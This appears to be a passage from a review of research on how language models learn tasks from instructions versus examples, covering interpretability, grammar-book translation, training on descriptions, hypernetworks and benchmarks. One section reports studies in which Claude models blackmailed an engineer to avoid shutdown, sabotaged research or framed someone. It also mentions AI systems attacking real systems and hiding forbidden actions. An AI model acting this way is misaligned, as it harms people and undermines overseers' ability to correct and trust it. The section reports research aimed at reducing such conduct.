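Davidson and colleagues caution that their method might have missed a representation that instructions and demonstrations share. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for one with a different technique, which translates a head's output directly into the words it makes more likely. Some heads' outputs translated into words that named the task. For example, one head's output translated as "cities" for both "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" and "The capital city of Japan is". On average across tasks, 73% of these heads were common to both styles of prompt.

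The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of prompts. A causal test gives stronger support. Yang and colleagues recorded the heads' average activity under each style of prompt, then inserted it while the model processed the bare prompt "Japan:". Activity from the two styles raised accuracy by similar amounts, but activity from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not. These heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the mechanism.

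These heads also help explain why equivalent prompts give different results. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated the heads more weakly, and strengthening that activity corrected some of the answers. Ambiguous examples could activate a different task from the intended one. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered with a country, "America", when the intended answer was the manufacturer, Dodge.

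*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) traced when a model forms its representation of an instruction. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the representation was in place at the instruction's last token, before the model had read the item it was to work on. In one instruction, the first sentence asked whether an animal can fly and the second requested a yes-or-no answer. The full stop after the first sentence mattered more than the one after the second, apparently because the task had already been fully stated by then.

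A simple classifier could identify the task from these representations with more than 98% accuracy, even in the pretrained models. In the 1-billion-parameter models, most instructions activated the same heads in the early layers but different heads in the later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the representation determines which later pathway handles the item, and that it acquires this role through instruction tuning.

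They also found that inserting the representation at two layers at once had a larger effect than the sum of inserting it at each layer separately. Testing one component at a time, as the search for function vectors does with heads, can therefore underestimate the effect of components that work only in combination. This may partly explain the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found. All of these studies used short, simple tasks, and the models in the instruction experiments were all much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

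### Selection, teaching and new tasks

An instruction seems to be more than a substitute for examples, because the two use some separate attention heads and post-training affects them differently. Models seem to process them differently at first, then rely partly on the same heads, which represent the task itself. This is compatible with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, which does not depend on which heads a model uses.

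The internal evidence does not show that the selected task was already in the training text. Researchers build function vectors from prompts on which the model succeeds, and they have mostly used tasks that are common on the web, such as antonyms and capitals. A model that had just learned an unfamiliar rule from an instruction might well form a vector for it too. Similarly, in the small networks of Riveland and Pouget, the instruction for a task that the network had certainly never practised put it into a suitable internal state. Todd and colleagues found that adding function vectors together could sometimes trigger a combined task. A model that can select combinations can do tasks that no training text demonstrates, and whether the instruction selected such a task or taught it is partly a matter of definition.

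Finding task information inside a model also does not show which parts of a concept the model has recovered, or whether it has mixed in something irrelevant (*Beyond Prediction*, 2026).

The training experiments also do not rule out that held-out tasks may have leaked into pretraining. They show that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to follow ordinary instructions, but LIMA's prompts and AlpacaEval's requests cover things people write about online. Benchmarks with invented rules, such as CL-bench, address the leakage objection more directly.

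## Direct comparisons of instructions and examples in the prompt

The most direct way to compare instructions with examples is to give a model the same task in both forms and compare its answers. Researchers can do this in the prompt, but an early attempt to measure the difference used fine-tuning. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter model trained to fill in missing words. In the standard version, they added a new layer that turns the model's internal state into one of the allowed labels. In the other version, they put each item into a template with a gap. For a yes-or-no question about a passage, for example, the template added the words "Based on the previous passage", and the model filled the gap with "Yes" or "No".

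Le Scao and Rush trained the template version and the standard version on 10 labelled items, then on steadily more, up to the full dataset. If the template version reaches 70% accuracy after 100 items and the standard version needs 300, the template saves 200 items at that level. They averaged this saving over all the accuracy levels that both versions reached. The average is an effective sample size, counted in fine-tuning examples instead of examples in the prompt.

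| Dataset | Task | Items saved by the template | Items saved with first names as answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Inference | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 752 | 453 |
| MultiRC | Multiple-choice questions about a passage | 384 | 309 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 288 | – |
| RTE | Inference | 282 | −122 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 281 | – |
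| CB | Inference | 90 | 12 |
| WiC | Decide if a word has the same meaning in two sentences | −424 | −70 |

The COPA and MultiRC figures have margins of error almost as large as the figures themselves. On WiC, the model learned faster without the template.

For the last column, Le Scao and Rush replaced answers such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, whose meaning the model could learn only from the labels. This removed all or most of the template's benefit on RTE and CB but almost none on MNLI, so its value on MNLI did not depend on meaningful answer words. It may not have depended much on the description either. The template let RoBERTa fill a gap, as it had in pretraining, while the added layer had to be trained from scratch. Different templates for the same task also gave similar results, as we would expect if format mattered more than wording. The 3,506 items are therefore better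 seen as the value of a familiar format plus a short description than as the value of an instruction.

### One grammar book

A grammar book contains both instructions and examples: it explains the rules of a language in prose and illustrates them with translated sentences. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could use one to learn to translate Kalamang, a Papuan language that *Cartridges* (2025) describes as having "virtually no web presence". They put a 500-page Kalamang grammar in the prompt and had models translate to and from English. The models did much better with the book than without it, which suggested that they could learn a language from a written description. But the book also has more than 1,000 translated sentences, and the experiment did not separate the effect of these examples from the effect of the explanations.

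In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) divided the grammar book into explanations and translated material, then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and compares the short runs of characters, single words and word pairs in each translation with those in a reference translation. The score falls both when the translation lacks pieces found in the reference and when it contains pieces the reference lacks. A word with the right stem but the wrong ending earns partial credit, and matching word pairs reward correct order.

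| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated words and sentences | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's sentences, cleaned up, with a gloss for each word | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
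| Five similar sentences for each word of the test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Aycock and colleagues report that adding the explanations changed scores by +0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and −0.3 into English, but the two figures use different baselines. The +0.7 compares the whole book with the cleaned-up sentences, while the −0.3 compares it with the book's own translated material. Against that translated material, adding the explanations raised the score into Kalamang by 3.6 points. Removing the examples had a much larger effect. The explanations alone scored 8.2 points below the translated material alone into Kalamang, and 7.2 below it into English.

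The explanations did help when the model had nothing else, roughly doubling its scores. Aycock and colleagues attribute this kind of gain to vocabulary, since the explanations mention many Kalamang words. Across all their prompts, scores rose with the share of the test sentences' words that the prompt contained. Prompts with more explanation also tend to contain more words, so this pattern does not prove that the rules contributed nothing. It does explain why a word list did better than a text nine times its length, and why 800 tokens of well-chosen sentences produced better translations into Kalamang than the whole book.

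A translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the book's sentences, scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English. In Guarani, which Gemini already knew to some extent, its scores fell from 26.6 with no book to 22.2 with a whole grammar book when translating into Guarani, and from 41.3 to 38.7 when translating into English.

Aycock and colleagues also tested Gemini on two tasks about grammar itself: picking the original of two Kalamang sentences, one with its words rearranged, and labelling the parts of Kalamang words with their meanings and grammatical functions. Even on these tasks, where explanations might be expected to help more, the translated material alone did as well as the whole book or better. Replacing the book's explanations with a standardised list of grammatical features, such as word order, gave the best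 results, but only by up to 3 points on the first task and 0.7 on the second. The explanations may have been of little help partly because of their wording. The book's author wrote them to describe the language to linguists, so the experiment does not show how well a model would use instructions written for a translator.

### What later studies add

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tried to train small models to use reference material better. Their prompts contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and two grammar passages. They rewarded the models for good translations of languages other than Kalamang, then tested them on Kalamang. When translating into Kalamang, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 25.6 to 34.6 on chrF, a version of the measure that ignores whole words.

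Grammar explanations still contributed the least. Removing only the grammar passages lowered the score by 1.5 points for translation into Kalamang and 0.2 points for translation into English. Removing only the translated sentences lowered it by 7.3 and 9.1 points, and removing only the dictionary lowered it by 8.4 and 7.0. But a program chose the grammar passages by how much text they shared with the sentence in the prompt, which is a poor way to find the relevant rule, so many of the passages may have been irrelevant.

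*Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this difficulty by giving models only rules that applied to the sentence being translated. It studied translation into English from Xibe, spoken in northwest China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. All the prompts included dictionary entries. Some added the relevant rules as a list, and others worked the same rules into a step-by-step analysis of the sentence. The analysis explained how the words fit together and left blanks for the model to fill with a translation of each phrase.

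The list did not consistently improve on the dictionary alone, and it sometimes made small models worse. The step-by-step analysis helped nearly all the models. Another language model rated how much of the meaning each translation preserved, from 0 to 100. When the analysis replaced the list, the average rating on Chintang rose from 43 to 65 for Gemma 4 31B and from 24 to 46 for Qwen3-8B. On Xibe, it rose from 60 to 63 for Gemma and from 36 to 43 for Qwen.

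These models could therefore use grammatical information once someone had worked out how it applied to the sentence. The analyses came from linguists' annotations, so they also included the structure of each sentence, which a grammar book can't provide for sentences its author has never seen. When Pei and colleagues fine-tuned models to write the analyses themselves, the models copied the format but made many mistakes in the content, and their translations improved much less. The results suggest that the main difficulty is applying a general rule to a particular sentence.

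Models also have difficulty applying rules in artificial languages. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) gave models a formal grammar and a sentence, with no sample translations, and found weaknesses with larger grammars and unfamiliar scripts. These grammars lack the ambiguity of a real language, so they should have been easier to apply. Neither Pei and colleagues nor Šnajdr and colleagues tested the leading commercial models of 2026, which may be better at applying rules.

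### Turning examples into instructions

A model can also use examples to write an instruction, and then work from the instruction alone. If it does as well as it did with the examples, the instruction has captured what mattered in them. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) tested this on 24 simple tasks, such as forming plurals, adding numbers and making sentences more formal. They showed a model five inputs with their outputs, told it that a friend had produced the outputs by following an instruction, and had it complete the instruction. They then gave each instruction to a language model without examples and scored its answers on 100 new inputs.

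On average, instructions written by people scored 66.4, InstructGPT's scored 43.6 (65.7% of the human score), and GPT-3's scored 6.5 (9.8%). GPT-3 usually wrote an empty phrase such as "The friend's output was". The two models did about equally well on many of the tasks when they worked directly from the examples, so GPT-3 could often follow a pattern that it could not describe.

InstructGPT sometimes had the same trouble. Given five examples, it turned new sentences into the passive correctly every time, but 98% of the instructions it wrote for this task were only to swap the subject and the object. Following that instruction changes "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". It also found antonyms from examples 83% of the time, but its most common instruction for that task was "Reverse the input", and the model given this instruction spelled the words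 backwards. Other bad instructions did no harm because the model following them corrected the mistake. One was to add an "s" to each word, but the model still wrote "lives" for "life". The score therefore depends on that model's knowledge as well as on the instruction.

By 2025, models could write much better instructions. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) gave GPT-4.1 100 or 150 solved examples of a task, with reasoning for each answer, and had it summarise the knowledge needed to do the task. They then used this "cheat sheet" in place of the examples, keeping two of them to show the answer format. They chose eight reasoning tasks on which many examples had worked better than a few.

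| Prompt | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 8 examples chosen for similarity to the question (best of three methods) | 89.1% | 2,294 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0% | 2,036 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |

The cheat sheet provided about three-quarters of the benefit of the additional examples in a twentieth of the space. The sheets that GPT-4.1 wrote also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on most of the tasks where examples had helped it. The method shortens the prompt but does not reduce the labelling work, because someone still had to collect the labelled examples first.

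The cheat sheet did worst on a task about pronouns, where the right answer is "ambiguous" unless the sentence logically settles who the pronoun refers to. GPT-4.1 had included advice to use knowledge of the world, for instance to guess that "their office" means a director's office because meetings usually take place there. When Honda and colleagues replaced this advice with a sentence forbidding it, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. They could find the mistake because it was written in the prompt, whereas a prompt containing 150 examples would not show what wrong conclusion a model had drawn from them.

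### People explaining puzzles to each other

These failures raise the question of how well people can put a rule into words. *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares next to altered versions, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. One participant saw the examples and described the rule, and another had to apply it to the new grid from the description alone.

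For 354 of the puzzles, or 88%, at least one description enabled someone to produce the right grid. A description can therefore replace the examples for most puzzles, but participants who worked from a description succeeded only about half the time. The writers could read earlier descriptions of the same puzzle, so the 88% reflects the best result of several attempts. Acquaviva and colleagues cite a separate study in which most people solved over 80% of a subset of the puzzles from the examples, which suggests that people do better with the examples than with a typical description.

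In the successful descriptions, remarks about what to look for and ways to check the result were about as common as directions on what to do. Examples provide such a check automatically, because a solver who has misunderstood the rule will find that their version gives the wrong output for one of them.

The researchers' software relied heavily on checking programs against the examples. It searched for a short program that would solve each puzzle, and found one for 18 of 183 test puzzles from the examples alone, but for at most one puzzle from a description alone. With both, and with extra training on artificial descriptions, it solved 22. It used the descriptions to choose which programs to try and the examples to rule out wrong ones. Current models are far better at such puzzles, but a worked example can still reveal that someone has misread an instruction.

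### Where a rule stops applying

Examples show what a rule does but not where it stops applying. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with FakeContext-Bench, a benchmark of 3,500 questions about 700 false theories in subjects from physics to history. In one prompt, a user presents a personal theory of mechanics in which force equals mass times final velocity, divided by time. The prompt includes three worked examples that apply the formula. In one, a 5 kg object speeds up from 7 to 14 m/s in 2 seconds, and the force is given as 5 × 14 / 2 = 35.

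The user then asks for the average net force on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The user's formula gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons, but force depends on the change in velocity, so the correct answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

Li and colleagues measured how often models gave the true answer, as a share of responses that matched either the true answer or the false theory. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 55%, Kimi K3 got 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 14%. The examples drew pretrained Qwen3 models toward the false theory more than the user's statement of it did. Removing the examples raised the share of true answers by 30 percentage points on average, while removing the statement raised it by 8.

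Models that were better at learning from examples were not better at resisting them. The largest Qwen3 model tested had 72% accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples, compared with 45% for the smallest, but its share of true answers on FakeContext-Bench was slightly lower, at 24% compared with 28%. Training a 14-billion-parameter model to follow examples with arbitrary labels lowered its share of true answers from 24% to 8%.

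Some of these answers may not be mistakes. A user who supplies a formula and three worked examples may want the model to continue in the same way, and Li and colleagues did not test what people would do. The word "actual" in the question favours the physical answer, but the user also claims that the theory holds for real objects. A sentence such as "this formula is only for the exercise" would remove the doubt, which more examples from the same theory could not do. The benchmark does not show how well models would follow such an instruction, because none of its prompts includes an explicit statement that the theory is false or does not apply.

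### Which tasks suit which format

Instructions work well when the rule is short and the reader already knows the concepts it uses. The cheat sheets replaced over a hundred examples on tasks of this kind, and most of the grid puzzles could be explained with ordinary words for colours, shapes and positions. Instructions can fail when the writer leaves out part of the rule. On the passive task, InstructGPT's description was short and clear but omitted the change to the verb, so every answer that followed it literally was wrong. A single example would have shown that the verb changes.

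Examples are well suited to teaching a large vocabulary, because the connection between a word and its meaning is mostly arbitrary and cannot be reduced to a rule. Even a dictionary entry is in effect an example of how to translate one word. This is probably why explanations contributed so little to Kalamang translation. A learner who knows where the verb goes still cannot translate a sentence without knowing the verb. This limited benefit is also what the theory predicts, since an instruction helps little while much of the task remains undescribed. The theory also predicts that explanations should become more useful once the model has the vocabulary, but Pei and colleagues found this only when the prompt also showed how the rules applied.

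Examples should also work better than instructions when a task depends on fine distinctions of style or perception, since a particular writer's tone or a slight difference in shade is hard to describe. These studies provide little evidence either way. The squares in the grid puzzles have clearly different colours, and the only stylistic task that Honovich and colleagues used was formality, for which "Use formal language" is an adequate instruction because readers already know roughly what formal language is. A fair test would need to use a style that has no name, and give one group of models a careful description of it and another group samples.

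## Instructions and descriptions used as training data

An instruction-tuned model still needs the instruction in its prompt every time. If it could learn a task by training on the task's description, users could leave the instruction out of the prompt. Pretraining text also contains many manuals, rules and algorithms with few worked examples, so it matters whether a model learns to do what such text describes or only to reproduce the text.

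There is some reason to expect that a model trained on a description of a behaviour will learn only to reproduce the description. Training on the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" makes the word "German" more probable after "The Pangolin chatbot answers in", but it doesn't require the model to answer a question in German.

### Descriptions of imaginary chatbots

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn a task from descriptions in its training data. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answered in German, for example, and Aardvark gave a country's international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300 copies of each chatbot's description, then asked it how each chatbot would respond to new questions, using prompts that named the chatbot but not its task. GPT-3 scored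 at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading.

Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised the score to 17%. Demonstrations of other chatbots' tasks did not help without paraphrases. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked in new ways, but acting on them was harder and improved more with size. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents, and the best model scored 9%.

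A description can affect behaviour even when the model seldom acts on it unprompted. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for writing positive film reviews, with a reward ten times larger for writing in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 steps, a model already trained on the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, while a model trained without them never discovered the larger reward.

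GPT-3 could already write German, so the description only had to connect a new name to a familiar task. The researchers acknowledge that tasks absent from pretraining would be a harder test.

### Two training orders

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, ran such a test with invented functions. Their instructions were mostly short Python programs, and the model had to work out what a program returns without having the program in its prompt. ("Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the calculation that determines how training should change each weight.)

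The method uses two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce. Let *s* be the text of an instruction, *c* a short prompt that identifies it, *x* an input and *y* the correct output. Then

instruction loss = −log p(*s* | *c*)

execution loss = −log p(*y* | *c*, *x*).

The first loss is low when the model can reproduce the program from its name or a similar cue. The second is low when the model can give the program's output for a particular input. Memorising the program is enough to reduce the first loss but does not necessarily reduce the second.

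The practice functions come with both code and worked executions, while the test functions come with code only. Cook and colleagues tried two training orders.

| Order | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Code and executions of the practice functions | Code of the test functions |
| Retroactive | Code of all the functions | Executions of the practice functions |

One of their functions, Blaankle, doubles a number and then removes any minus sign. Suppose that Blaankle is a test function, and that a practice function called Snurg triples a number and subtracts 4. In the proactive order, training goes as follows:

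1. The model trains on Snurg's code and on problems such as finding Snurg of 5, with the answer 11. Many other practice functions give it further chances to learn how code relates to outputs.
2. The model trains on Blaankle's code, which adds *x* to itself and takes the absolute value of the result. It sees no outputs.
3. The test asks for Blaankle of −7, with no code in the prompt. The correct answer is 14.

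In the retroactive order, which uses the same test, the model first trains on the code of both functions and then on problems about Snurg. By then it can already reproduce Blaankle's code, and practice with Snurg may teach it to use code it has stored.

To explain the proactive order, Cook and colleagues argue that after the first stage, a weight change that makes a program's text more probable also makes its correct outputs more probable. This is an interpretation, since the experiments measured accuracy and not weight changes.

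The proactive order closely follows a two-stage procedure from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). Berglund and colleagues had also tested whether models learn which sources to trust. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two invented news outlets' conflicting descriptions of chatbots, along with evidence of which outlet was right about some of them. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 repeated that outlet's description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. GPT-3 only had to recall the description, but the result suggests that training can teach a model something like the reliability *p* in the Bayesian account of descriptions.

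### What the models learned from code

In the main experiment, Cook and colleagues used 100 practice functions, each with 30 worked executions, and 100 test functions. Before training, every model scored zero on the test functions, because a model can't guess what a function does from a name like Blaankle. Accuracy stayed low or negligible after training on only the test functions' code or only the practice functions. Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, gave the right output 37% of the time after training in the full proactive order.

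The order of training mattered too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned less when all the data was mixed together, although the difference shrank as the same code appeared more often. The researchers suggest that a model gains little from reading code before it has learned how code relates to outputs. Varied wording was also essential, as it had been for the chatbots. Cook and colleagues introduced the code with 20 different prompts, and the method worked poorly without them.

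Accuracy on test functions generally rose with the number of practice functions and with model size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 100 functions did about as well as a 1-billion-parameter one trained on 800.

The retroactive order worked best when its second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers. With supervised fine-tuning, the model at first memorised the practice executions and only later improved on test functions. On LeetCode, a collection of real programming problems, the retroactive order did no better than training on executions alone. The proactive order still helped there, even though the models could solve many of the problems beforehand.

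Models were more accurate when they had the code in the prompt than when they had only trained on it. They also did better when they wrote out intermediate steps, though they got some answers right without them. Some could combine functions they had learned separately, by applying one to the output of another, but only GPT-4o, the largest model tested, did this without writing out the steps.

Models learned less from English descriptions of the functions than from the code, though the gap was narrower for larger models. GPT-4o translated the code into English, describing Blaankle as a process that doubles a value and returns the absolute value of the result. Cook and colleagues suggest that prose is more ambiguous, or that pretraining better prepares models to reason from code. Ambiguity seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the English description of Blaankle is clear. The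 37% figure applies to instructions in a formal language, so a manual in ordinary prose would probably teach these models less.

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on invented algorithms in Python could also use those algorithms in programming languages left out of the fine-tuning. This is some evidence that a model trained on code can learn more than how to continue that code.

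### The price of replacing 100 examples

Cook and colleagues compared instructions with examples by training Qwen3-14B, after the same first stage of training, on either a new function's code or worked executions of that function. Training on one piece of code produced accuracy similar to or better than training on up to 100 executions.

The comparison leaves out the 100 × 30 = 3,000 worked executions used in the first stage. If each new instruction saves 100 examples, it takes 30 new functions to save 3,000. Someone who needs only one function would do better to collect 100 examples of it, assuming those examples work as well without the first stage.

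Like any effective sample size, the figure may be high partly because the model learns slowly from examples. Qwen3-14B still got most answers wrong after training on the code in the main experiment, and training on 100 executions of a short arithmetic function may have brought it only to about the same accuracy.

### Ciphers with unbalanced examples

An instruction can also correct a bias in the examples. Many simple ciphers shift each letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns A into D. Some shifts, especially 13, appear far more often than others on web pages, and a model trained on those pages may learn the common shifts without learning the general method.

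Cook and colleagues invented three variants of well-known ciphers and compared ways of teaching them to GPT-4o. When they trained the model on examples in which some shifts were much more common than others, its accuracy depended heavily on the shift. Training it on LeetCode problems and then on the ciphers' code made its accuracy more consistent across shifts. Training on both the code and the unbalanced examples gave the best results. The code specifies the rule for every shift, and the examples give the model practice in applying it.

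### Sentences from an unseen grammar

Cook and colleagues also tried the method with 200 artificial grammars. Each was a short list of formal rules, such as whether the verb comes before the object and whether adjectives come before nouns. The model first trained on rules and sample sentences from 100 grammars, then on only the rules of the other 100. In the test, it had to write sentences that fitted one of these other grammars without having the rules in the prompt, and a program checked the sentences.

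After either stage alone, the models did about as well as a program that strings words together at random. After both stages, they did far better, without writing any intermediate reasoning. Training in the retroactive order also helped, but less.

This looks more encouraging than the results with the Kalamang grammar book, but the task was much easier. All the grammars shared five small vocabularies, so the model had no new words to learn. Any valid sentence would also do, whereas a translator has to express a particular meaning.

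### Reading a fact and training on it

Training a model on a statement can teach it less than putting the same statement in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two using invented facts and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one dataset, they trained the model on the statement that Daphne Barrington, a fictional person, had directed a certain film. In the test, the model had to supply the name from the description, the reverse of the order in training.

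After fine-tuning, Gemini got almost none of these questions right. It always chose names that had followed descriptions in its training data, whichever description the question gave. With the whole dataset in its prompt instead, it got nearly all of the questions right. Putting the data in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning for drawing conclusions from pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

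Putting the data in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. When the facts formed a large connected system, as facts about animals do, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts supported the same answer. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the data. A smaller version of Gemini sometimes did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

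Lampinen and colleagues reduced the gap by having a language model read the training data in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this expanded set often worked better than putting the original data in the prompt. A model trained on one wording learns to produce that wording, and training on other versions teaches it more ways to use the same information. This probably also explains why paraphrases were so important for the chatbots and the Python functions.

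Most of these tests concern facts. The one test of a procedure used an invented operation on mathematical expressions, such as turning *b*ˣ into *x*ᵇ. The model learned it from examples, both in the prompt and through fine-tuning. The prompt worked better with few examples, but fine-tuning improved with more. The test included no written description of the operation, so it does not show whether a model would learn the operation better from rules in its prompt or from fine-tuning on those rules.

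### Turning a description directly into weights

Training a model on a new instruction changes its weights in many small steps. Alternatively, a second network, called a hypernetwork, can calculate a change to the weights in one step from a description of the task. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues introduced a well-known version, Text-to-LoRA, in 2025.

LoRA is a common method for fine-tuning a model cheaply. It leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model uses

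W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536. Ordinarily, training on labelled examples determines A and B. In Text-to-LoRA, as *PRISP* (2026) explains, the hypernetwork H takes a task description *t* and produces these matrices for every layer that is to change:

H(*t*) = {(A₁, B₁), …, (A_L, B_L)}.

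Dherin and colleagues derived a weight edit that would have the same effect as reading an instruction, but the model's weights don't actually change when it reads one. A hypernetwork does edit the weights, and the same edit applies to every input.

The hypernetwork must first learn from other tasks how descriptions relate to useful changes. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) describes Hypter, an early system of this kind. Its developers first fine-tuned a pretrained model on a set of tasks with their descriptions. They then froze the model and trained the hypernetwork to generate small added components that reduced the model's errors on those tasks. After that, Hypter could adapt to a new task from its description alone. The preparation therefore uses labelled examples of other tasks, as it does in the proactive order and in instruction tuning.

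Researchers have since extended the idea to longer and more varied texts. Doc-to-LoRA, which *MoEGen* (2026) lists among recent hypernetworks, converts a document's contents into weight changes. According to *vSFT* (2026), later systems do the same with code repositories and with written skills for software agents. *vSFT* uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights after a supervisor comments on the agent's work. People can store and edit the text in ordinary language and generate the weights only when they need them. This keeps some of the convenience of a prompt, but the task no longer takes up space in the prompt.

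### Teaching a model reasons for its conduct

Developers also use descriptions to teach models how to behave. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of bad behaviour on three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

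| Additional training | Size in tokens | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set resembled the tests least, because the person asking for advice faced the dilemma and the AI took no action. But training on it worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas like those in the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall score on a separate automated audit, which looked for bad behaviour in many other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce bad behaviour in such audits.

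Anthropic's released models showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations very different from the tests, it behaved badly much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas.

The advice set still consists of demonstrations, although they contain many explanations. Its success also depended on the quality of those demonstrations. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

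In an experiment closer to training on instructions, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The documents and conversations also improved scores on a version of the automated audit, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The stories show good conduct as well as describing it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the description.

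The models did not fully apply their training text to themselves. They gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", much as earlier models could recall a chatbot's description without acting on it. But models with better knowledge of the constitution tended to blackmail less often, so they had learned more than how to recite it.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post sets out the priorities of an Anthropic research team and presents no experiment, but it mentions more recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. This account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who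 showed that training on explanations and documents generalized further than training on test-like examples, but warned that their tests covered a limited set of situations. An improvement on a separate audit is better evidence of general learning than an improvement on the original test, but it does not show that the model will apply the same principles everywhere.

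## Tests with rules invented for the test

Making up a test's rules after a model has been trained avoids the risk that the task leaked into pretraining, so the task is new in the strictest sense. The message-sorting experiment by Nguyen and colleagues was a small test of this kind. CL-bench and ICLWorld, both from 2026, are larger. CL-bench uses long documents, and ICLWorld uses agents (models that operate software or robots).

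### What CL-bench contains

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released CL-bench in February. It has 500 documents, called contexts, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Specialists wrote both, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Prompts average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000. About half the tasks come in sequences where later tasks build on the answers to earlier ones.

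The specialists made the content new in three ways. They invented some of it, such as the legal system of a fictional country, with its own precedents. They altered real material, such as a scientific definition, so that a model answering from memory would get it wrong. They also used recent or obscure documents, such as manuals for newly released products. This last method is the least reliable, because a model may have read something similar.

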